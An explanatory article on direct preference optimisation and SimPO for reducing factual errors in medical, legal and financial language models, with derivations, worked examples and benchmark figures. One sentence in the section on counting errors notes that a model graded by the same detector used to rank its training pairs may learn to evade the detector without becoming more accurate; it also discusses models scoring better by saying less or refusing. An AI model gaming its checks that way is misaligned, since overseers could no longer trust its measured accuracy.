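# DPO and SimPO for reducing factual errors in domain-specific language models

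## Factual errors in specialised models, and the training steps involved

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Developers mostly use such training to make chatbots more helpful and agreeable, but it can target accuracy instead if the better answer in each pair is the more accurate one. Researchers have tried this on models for medicine, law, finance and programming, where a fluent mistake can cause serious harm. Two questions are whether a model trained this way makes fewer false statements than one trained only to imitate good answers, and whether the choice between DPO and SimPO matters. There is far more evidence on the first question than on the second.

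### What counts as an error

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false, or that the supplied source text or image does not support. The term therefore covers failures of both factuality and faithfulness. Factuality is agreement with established facts about the world. A model that tells a patient that antibiotics cure influenza fails on factuality, whatever documents the prompt contained. Faithfulness is agreement with the source document, record or image that the user supplied. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that places a left-lung lesion in the right lung. The statement is wrong because it contradicts the image, although no medical fact rules out a lesion in the right lung.

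A summary can be faithful to its source but factually wrong, or accurate but unfaithful. If a summary adds that a diabetic patient takes metformin and the record does not list the drug, the summary is unfaithful even if the patient does take it. A summary that copies a wrong blood group from the record is faithful but false. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) also distinguish intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, from extrinsic errors, which add something the source cannot confirm, though these additions are often accurate. They classify disobeyed instructions and faulty arithmetic as faithfulness errors too, a broader use of the term than most domain studies need. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, use "hallucination" only for factually incorrect statements. Reported reductions in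 hallucinations may therefore refer to different kinds of error in different papers.

The kind of error that matters depends on the task. In closed-book question answering, the model has no documents or search tool, so only factuality matters. Summarising a patient's record or describing an X-ray mainly tests faithfulness. Citing a statute can test both, since the provision must exist and, if the prompt includes its text, the model's account must match it. An invented section number looks like a real one, so readers can catch it only by looking it up.

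### From a general model to a specialised one

A domain-specific model is a language model adapted to one field. Developers usually start with a general model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) through pretraining on a very large body of text. Some developers then continue this training on text from the field. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this optional step as a way to ground a model in medical knowledge before training it on particular tasks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next, and preference training, if used, comes last.

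*Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) describes a recent example of the early part of this route. The researchers filtered public web text down to a Japanese financial corpus and continued pretraining two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and gpt-oss-20b, on it. They then ran SFT on both the resulting models and the original ones to separate the effect of the extra pretraining from that of the fine-tuning. Training each model took about 240 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

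Preference training usually uses little data by comparison. Kim and colleagues found that recent work on models that read images typically used between 5,000 and 17,000 preference pairs. So little data seems unlikely to teach a model much new medicine or law. It more plausibly affects which answers the model gives, out of those it could already produce.

### What the training steps change

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since such products become tiny very quickly, researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

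$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *y<sub>t</sub>* is its *t*-th token, and π is the model. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is about −1.02. Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so adding a token never raises the total, and long answers tend to have lower totals than short ones.

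SFT further trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, adjusting its weights to raise the log-probability of each answer. The examples may come from human experts or, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025), from a stronger proprietary model.

This objective does not single out truth, because it gives the token for a drug dose the same weight as the token for a comma. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that nearly always answered "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be right, but it would incur a very high loss if the training text used any other wording. A model that spread its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, would probably have a lower loss but be less accurate. SFT also includes no examples of bad answers, so it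 gives the model no direct signal about which statements to avoid, and it increased errors in some of the medical tests by Kim and colleagues.

Preference training supplies the missing contrast through preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen (better) answer and a rejected (worse) one. People can rank the answers, but researchers often automate the ranking when the goal is factual accuracy. One way is to sample several answers from the model, score each for accuracy and prefer the one with the higher score in each pair. Ten answers to one prompt yield 45 possible pairs, minus any ties. Another way is to introduce an error into a correct answer. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace "right" with "left" in a description while keeping the other clinical details, the length and the tone the same, so that the two answers differed in little besides the error.

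To turn rankings into something a computer can optimise, both DPO and SimPO rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a numerical reward *r* and sets the probability that the chosen answer *y<sub>w</sub>* beats the rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>* at

$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

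When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 50%. If its reward is one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it is three points higher, 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so it stays the same if both rewards fall by ten points. DPO and SimPO both compute the reward from the log-probabilities of the model being trained. DPO measures them against a frozen copy of the starting model, while SimPO averages them over the answer's tokens.

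The formula also does not include the reason one answer was preferred. It treats a pair in which one answer contains a fatal dosing error the same way as a pair in which one answer misdates a conference. If the accurate answers in a dataset also tend to be short, training can make the model's answers shorter as well as more accurate.

Many teams use low-rank adapters (LoRA) for SFT and preference training to save memory. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes them and adds a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, and training changes only these. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it has 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many. Switching the adapter off recovers the underlying model, which is convenient for methods such as DPO that need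 a frozen copy for comparison. LoRA limits how a model can change but does not alter the training objective, so developers can combine it with any of these losses.

### How researchers count errors

Short factual questions are the easiest to mark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put 6,000 questions on fields including health, law and software to models without any tools, and told the models to answer only if confident. A second model then sorted the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. Asked for the heating value of a certain kind of coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. Accuracy is the share of all questions with a correct answer. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" has a different denominator:

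$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. Leading general models still differ widely in how often they guess. On a revised version of the test in October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

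Longer answers mix true and false statements, so researchers break them into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. "Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris" contains one claim about a year and another about a city. FactScore, the tool that Tian and colleagues used, has one language model extract the claims and another compare each with a Wikipedia article. The score is the share of claims that the article supports. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check a single generated biography by hand. The automatic method is faster, but it needs a good reference text, which may not exist in a narrow specialism.

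For tasks with a source or an expert's reference answer, evaluators can instead check each statement in the reference against the output. Kim and colleagues split the reference report into clinical statements and had a language model judge whether the output entailed, partly entailed or contradicted each one, or had no bearing on it. Completeness is the share of reference statements that the output entails, and contradiction is the share that it contradicts. If a reference contains ten statements and the output reproduces four, contradicts one and omits five, completeness is 40% and contradiction is 10%. Because only statements from the reference are counted, an invented finding on a point that the reference never mentions affects neither score.

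Other studies run a hallucination detector over the output and count what it flags. Alansari and Luqman describe several types of detector and their weaknesses. Detectors that retrieve outside evidence depend on the quality of that evidence. Those that measure a model's uncertainty often miss errors made with high confidence, and those that look for disagreement between repeated answers have trouble detecting subtle factual mistakes. Detectors trained on labelled examples need good labels, while methods that compare numerical representations of texts can become less accurate outside the domain they were built for. This last weakness is a particular problem for specialised models. If researchers use the same detector to rank the training pairs and to grade the result, a model may also learn to avoid being flagged without becoming more accurate.

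Human review is the most trustworthy check, but also the scarcest. Experts can also judge how serious an error is, which most automatic counts cannot do. The two experts who reviewed outputs for Kim and colleagues distinguished severe misreadings of an image, which could compromise a diagnosis, from minor ones that left the clinical meaning largely intact. They reviewed 80 cases, while the automatic test of X-ray reports alone covered more than a thousand.

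Different scoring methods can give different results for the same model. When Tian and colleagues hired people to check a model after SFT, the checkers rated 58% of the facts in its biographies correct, while FactScore gave 67%. On medical questions, the human score was higher, at 66% compared with 53% from FactScore. It is therefore much safer to compare results within one study, under one method, than to compare raw percentages across studies.

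### Fewer errors or less information

A model can lower its error count simply by saying less. Take three invented answers to the same medical question:

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Shortened | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Corrected | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The shortened answer has the fewest errors, a third as many as the original, and a higher share of its claims are true, but it leaves out six of the original's true statements. The corrected answer is more accurate and much more informative than the shortened one, but it would rank second in a study that reported only the number of false claims.

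Real experiments show the same pattern. In one test by Tian and colleagues, biographies from a small Llama model after SFT averaged 13.8 correct and 12.2 incorrect facts. Preference training on pairs ranked by model confidence cut the incorrect facts to 2.9, but also reduced the correct ones to 10.6. Most readers would accept that trade-off. It was less clearly worthwhile for one of the medical image models that Kim and colleagues trained with a variant of DPO. Contradictions in its captions fell from 19.6% to 9.4%, but completeness, which measures how much of the reference the captions covered, fell from an already low 9.1% to 8.2%.

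In the extreme case, a model refuses every question. Jackson and colleagues' main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts a refusal as zero, and such a model would have come fourth among the 36 they tested. In a less extreme comparison from the same 2025 results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. That works out to about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions for GPT-5 and 22 for Haiku, but Haiku also gave 23 fewer right answers.

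Which of the two is preferable depends on how harmful errors and omissions are. A lawyer who can look up a citation loses little if a model leaves it out, but omitting a finding from a radiology report may harm the patient as surely as including a false one. Studies therefore need to measure retained information as well as errors, for example by the number of correct claims, completeness or the share of questions attempted. Otherwise, they cannot show whether a model has become more accurate or only makes fewer claims.

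## What DPO and SimPO each optimise

DPO and SimPO train on the same kind of preference pairs and use the same Bradley–Terry formula, but they compute the reward differently. DPO rewards an answer for how much more probable it has become since preference training began, while SimPO rewards it for how probable it is now. The difference matters when the model strongly favoured a false answer at the start, because that answer can remain more probable than the true one even after the gap between them has narrowed greatly.

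### Deriving DPO

DPO is a shortcut through an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to human rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, put the cost of the classic version at four models in memory at once, against two for DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the RLHF objective without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. That objective is

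$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained, with weights θ. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over prompts *x* from the dataset 𝒟 and answers *y* that the model samples, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)) over answers from π<sub>θ</sub>. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference.

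For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is therefore the average of *r* − β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>). Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Since *r*/β is the logarithm of exp(*r*/β), it can move into the denominator, which becomes π<sub>ref</sub> exp(*r*/β). Over all possible answers these values do not add up to one, as probabilities must. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function *Z*(*x*), fixes that and gives a proper distribution:

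$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π<sub>θ</sub> and π\*, minus log *Z*(*x*). Training cannot change *Z*(*x*), which depends only on the reference model and the reward. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π<sub>θ</sub> equals π\*, so π\* is the optimal policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model that chooses outputs).

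Suppose the reference model gives a true answer 20% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the true answer's share by e², about 7.4, then rescales both shares to total 100%, which raises the true answer to 65%. With β = 1, the factor is only 2.7 and the true answer reaches 40%, because a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

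In practice nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because the sum covers every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences of just 12 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term β log *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO then puts the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in place of the unknown π\* and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded preferences:

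$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average is now over the preference pairs in the dataset, where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the rejected one. Δ(*y*) stands for log(π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)), the change in an answer's log-probability since preference training began. The answer's implicit reward is βΔ(*y*), and the pair's margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so *Z*(*x*) can be dropped.

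The derivation assumes the model is flexible enough to represent π\*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example where the model cannot. In that example, DPO lowers the probability of a better answer and raises that of a worse one, even with unlimited preference data and a perfectly minimised loss. The outcome also depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

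Reaching π\* may not be enough either. In the invented case with β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the false answer 60%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that π\* favours the chosen answer only if

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the example, the left side is −1.39. The right side is −1 when β = 1, so the condition fails, and −2 when β = 0.5, so it holds. Yang and colleagues treat this as a hidden condition for DPO's equivalence to RLHF. The algebra above does not require it, but it matters a good deal to a developer who wants true answers to become more probable than false ones, rather than only to narrow the gap.

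### How DPO weights each pair

The gradient of a loss, written ∇<sub>θ</sub>, is the direction in which changing the weights increases the loss fastest. Training takes small steps the opposite way. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w_{\mathrm{DPO}}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

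$$w_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_l)-\beta\,\Delta(y_w)\big)$$

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The weight *w*<sub>DPO</sub>, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this push. It equals one minus the current Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded preference, so it shrinks as the margin grows.

Before the first training step, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out. A pair therefore starts with the same weight whether the model overwhelmingly favours the true response or the false one.

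The weight also restrains how far training pushes the model. Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method that raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without the weight. The resulting model, asked to summarise Reddit posts, produced a few words and then "when" over and over.

### Building SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, started from the observation that no reference model is present when a trained model writes an answer. DPO's reward can therefore rise while the answer remains improbable. They replaced it with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, multiplied by a constant:

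$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\beta\cdot\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. In SimPO, β only sets the scale of the reward, with no KL penalty as in DPO, so developers usually give it a much larger value.

Dividing by |*y*| is length normalisation. Before multiplying by β, a 24-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 would score −16.6 without normalisation, and a 12-token answer with the same token probabilities would score −8.3. With normalisation, both score −0.69. If the chosen answer is the longer one, a reward based on the total log-probability forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to offset their lower scores, which Meng and colleagues say makes degenerate text more likely.

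The other addition is the target margin γ, a positive number that SimPO subtracts from the difference in rewards. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w)-r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

With γ = 1, the formula gives the chosen answer a 27% chance of being preferred, rather than 50%, when both answers have equal rewards. The chosen answer's reward must be one point higher to bring that chance to 50%. If β = 2, a one-point lead means that the chosen answer's tokens are typically about 1.65 times as probable as those of the rejected one.

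SimPO's gradient has the same overall shape as DPO's:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w_{\mathrm{SimPO}}\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

$$w_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\gamma\right)$$

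The weight is highest when the model currently gives the rejected answer a higher probability per token than the chosen one. It does not depend on how the model ranked the two answers at the start of training.

Length normalisation also changes how much each token's gradient is scaled. DPO multiplies every token's gradient by β*w*<sub>DPO</sub>, however long the answer is. A 200-token answer therefore contributes ten times as many gradient terms as a 20-token answer, and long answers can dominate training. SimPO multiplies each token's gradient by β*w*<sub>SimPO</sub>/|*y*|. With β = 2, this multiplier is 0.1*w*<sub>SimPO</sub> for a 20-token answer and 0.01*w*<sub>SimPO</sub> for a 200-token answer.

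SimPO's length normalisation evens out the influence of long and short answers, but it weakens the training signal for a small error in a long answer. If a 200-token answer contains one wrong dose, the gradient on the tokens that state it is a tenth of what it would be in a 20-token answer with the same pair weight.

When researchers make a pair by inserting an error into a correct answer, the two answers share every token up to the error. In DPO, the gradients from these shared tokens cancel exactly. In SimPO, they cancel only if the answers have the same length. Otherwise, training slightly lowers the probability of the shared tokens when the chosen answer is longer and slightly raises it when the chosen answer is shorter. Keeping the length constant, as Kim and colleagues did, avoids this side effect.

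### A pair that DPO treats as nearly learned

For example, a prompt might have a true and a false answer, each 12 tokens long. The reference model gives the true answer a log-probability of −30 and the false one −15, so it is about 3.3 million times more likely to produce the false answer. Partway through training, the true answer's log-probability has risen to −18, while the false answer's is still −15.

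With β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 × (−18 + 30) = 1.2 for the true answer and 0.1 × (−15 + 15) = 0 for the false one. The margin is 1.2, which gives a loss of 0.26 and a weight of 0.23. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's reward is 2 × (−18/12) = −3 for the true answer and 2 × (−15/12) = −2.5 for the false one. The difference is −0.5, or −1.5 after subtracting γ, which gives a loss of 1.70 and a weight of 0.82.

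The false answer is still about 20 (e³) times more probable than the true one, but DPO's weight has dropped to less than half its starting value because the true answer has gained so much probability relative to the reference model. The table shows the same pair as the true answer's log-probability rises further and the false answer's stays at −15.

| Log-probability of the true answer | More probable answer | DPO loss | DPO weight | SimPO loss | SimPO weight |
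|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −30 (start) | False, 3.3 million times | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3.53 | 0.97 |
| −18 | False, 20 times | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| −15 | Neither | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −9 | True, 400 times | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The two losses have different scales, so the weights are more usefully compared down each column. A new pair in the same DPO batch would have a weight of 0.50, more than twice this pair's weight, even if the model already ranked the new pair correctly. SimPO's weight on the example reaches 0.50 only when the true answer is about 400 times more probable.

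Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this fading of DPO's signal "premature satisfaction". DPO does keep pushing in the right direction, since its weight never reaches zero, and with enough steps the true answer would overtake. The practical danger is that training ends first. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived the loss at which a pair changes order:

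$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Here *c* is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one. In the example, *c* is 15 and the threshold is 0.20. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.26, which would look like good progress on a training chart, but the ranking has not changed. The threshold falls quickly as the reference model's error grows, and is below 0.01 at *c* = 50.

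Developers who train with DPO often track "reward accuracy", the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. The example counts as correct on that measure, so a high reward accuracy does not show that true answers have become more probable than false ones.

### How often reward and likelihood disagree

The DPO reward often ranks a pair of answers differently from their average log-probabilities. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large public set of chatbot preferences, and examined the training pairs that the DPO reward ranked correctly. In almost half of them, the rejected answer had the higher average log-probability. In SimPO the two rankings always agree, because the reward is the average log-probability times a constant.

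Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in most of the publicly available preference-trained models they tested, which ranked fewer than 60% of preference pairs correctly by likelihood on several common datasets. Some of these models were trained with RLHF, so the weakness is not unique to DPO. They also tracked Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, during DPO training on dialogue preferences. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, it correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had misranked. Its ranking improved substantially only long after it had begun to overfit.

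SimPO removes the mismatch between reward and average likelihood, but it can still leave pairs in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues scored UltraFeedback training pairs with a model already trained with SimPO, and the rejected answer still had the higher total log-probability in about 45% of them.

SimPO's average log-probability also matches generation less closely than the SimPO paper suggests. A model normally samples one token at a time, so the chance of a whole answer depends on its total log-probability, not the average. Averages do matter in beam search, which compares several partial answers and often normalises for length. Chen and colleagues caution that nobody has a clear way to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so a ranking based on it may mean little in practice. The total and the average agree in the worked example only because both answers have 12 tokens.

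The order of two particular answers does not determine what a model will tell its users. At a log-probability of −15, the false answer would appear word for word about three times in ten million samples. The model's accuracy in use depends on whether the learned preference generalises to the many other ways of stating the same fact, which neither loss measures.

### What SimPO's parts contribute, and what it saves

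Meng and colleagues tested SimPO's two additions by removing them one at a time. They used two versions of the open model Mistral 7B, the base model after SFT on public data and the developer's instruction-tuned version. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers.

| Training | Base model after SFT | Instruction-tuned model |
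|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |

Length normalisation matters most to SimPO's performance. Without it, SimPO fell well below DPO on both models and produced long, repetitive text, so dropping the reference model cannot by itself explain SimPO's advantage. The target margin, γ, made a clear difference on the base model and a small one on the other model. Raising γ kept increasing the share of held-out pairs that the reward ranked correctly, but beyond a certain point the answers got worse.

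Without length normalisation, SimPO did particularly badly on pairs whose chosen answer was shorter, and often gave the rejected answer the higher reward. That would be a serious flaw in factuality training, where the more accurate answer may be shorter because it leaves out false claims. DPO has no explicit correction for length, but its comparison with the reference model partly corrects for it, since a long answer has a low log-probability under both models. The correlation between answer length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. All these tests used general chat data, and the win rates reflect a judge's overall preference, which depends only partly on accuracy.

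In a test with Llama 3 8B on eight Nvidia H100 chips, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO cut run time by roughly 20% and peak memory per chip by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. They add that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if it runs the reference model separately.

Because DPO's reference model never changes, a developer can score every answer with it once before training and store the results, which come to 34,000 numbers for 17,000 pairs. The scoring still takes time, and newly sampled answers must be scored too. SimPO saves even less memory when training uses low-rank adapters, because DPO then doesn't need a second copy of the model. Saving compute and memory is therefore a weak reason to choose SimPO for specialist projects, which typically have a few thousand pairs.

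### Matching generation or staying near the start

The case for SimPO is strongest where the starting model is confidently wrong. These are often the errors that factuality training most needs to fix, and DPO's training signal fades too early on them. Meng and colleagues suggest that keeping a model close to a weak reference may not help it, and a specialist model that has learned a false drug interaction is a weak reference on that point.

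The case for DPO is that most of the starting model's behaviour is worth keeping. Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty in the original objective on the grounds that it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Xiao and colleagues describe experiments in which weakening the penalty generally helped, up to a point. When it became too weak, the models gave a small set of tokens drastically different probabilities and their output broke down.

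SimPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that their models still stayed reasonably close to it, which they attribute to a low learning rate, preference data from many domains and tasks, and the general robustness of large models. They saw no collapse with careful tuning, but accept that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output gets worse. A set of preference pairs about radiology or contract law does not cover many domains, so it lacks one of these three safeguards. Anyone using SimPO on such data should check that the model has kept its other abilities.

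DPO's reference model constrains training less than the method's derivation suggests. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the model generates during training, whereas DPO's loss is computed only on the two stored answers in each pair. Like SimPO's loss, it depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable.

Several researchers have tried approaches between DPO and SimPO. Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO uses the reference only on pairs where it already favours the chosen answer and treats it as neutral on the rest. In the worked example, this changes the margin from 1.2 to −0.3 and raises the weight from 0.23 to 0.57. At the end of one of their runs, the model ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly by likelihood, compared with 55.9% for DPO, a modest improvement. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic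 Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) instead replaces the reference with the latest model at each new stage of training. In the worked example, this would reset the margin to zero and the weight to 0.50.

Stronger updates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly help only if the labels are right. Yuan and colleagues warn that when a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, their variant may amplify the mistake more than DPO would. The same reasoning applies to SimPO, which gives the most weight to pairs where the model ranks the rejected answer furthest above the preferred one. If an automatic fact-checker has marked a true answer as false, and the model gives that answer a high probability, SimPO will push the model hard away from it. Accurate labels therefore matter even more for SimPO than for DPO.

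## How preference training changes the probability of false answers

The DPO and SimPO losses depend only on the gap between two answers' scores, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable. The probability they lose goes to other answers, which may be false. Most research on this problem consists of derivations, toy models and training runs on general data. It can explain how preference training might create false statements, but it cannot show how many false statements a medical or legal model makes in use.

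### When both answers become less probable

Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 50 mg. A preference pair has 50 mg as the chosen answer and 500 mg as the rejected one. A third answer, 5 mg, appears in no pair. To keep the arithmetic simple, each answer is a single token. The table gives the model's probability for each answer before training and after two possible training runs.

| Answer | Role in training | Before | Run A | Run B |
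|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 mg (true) | Chosen | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 500 mg (false) | Rejected | 40% | 7% | 2% |
| 5 mg (false) | None | 20% | 23% | 78% |

Runs A and B both make the true dose ten times as probable as the rejected one, so they have the same loss under either method. The DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 with β = 0.1, and the SimPO loss falls from 1.31 to 0.03 with β = 2 and γ = 1. However, the model gives a wrong dose 60% of the time before training, and this rate falls to 30% after run A but rises to 80% after run B.

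Run B can happen even though part of every update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up. All three answers depend on the same weights, so changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of the others.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen answers' average log-probability falls along with the loss. The displacement is benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen ones, such as the same dose in different words, and catastrophic if they are much worse, as in run B.

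Both harmless and harmful shifts in probability occurred in a very simple experiment. Each prompt asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was one token. After a short round of SFT on the preferred tokens, the researchers trained three small open models with DPO on a single prompt at a time. The preferred token's probability dropped by at least 21 percentage points at some stage of training. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because variants with the same meaning, such as "yes", became more likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the tokens that became more likely included the opposite answer, "Yes".

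The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. At each step it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Every token *v* has its own output vector *W<sub>v</sub>*, and the inner product of the two is the token's raw score, or logit. Widening the gap between two one-token answers moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Each logit *z<sub>v</sub>* then changes in proportion to

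$$\Delta z_v \;\propto\; W_v\cdot\big(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big)$$

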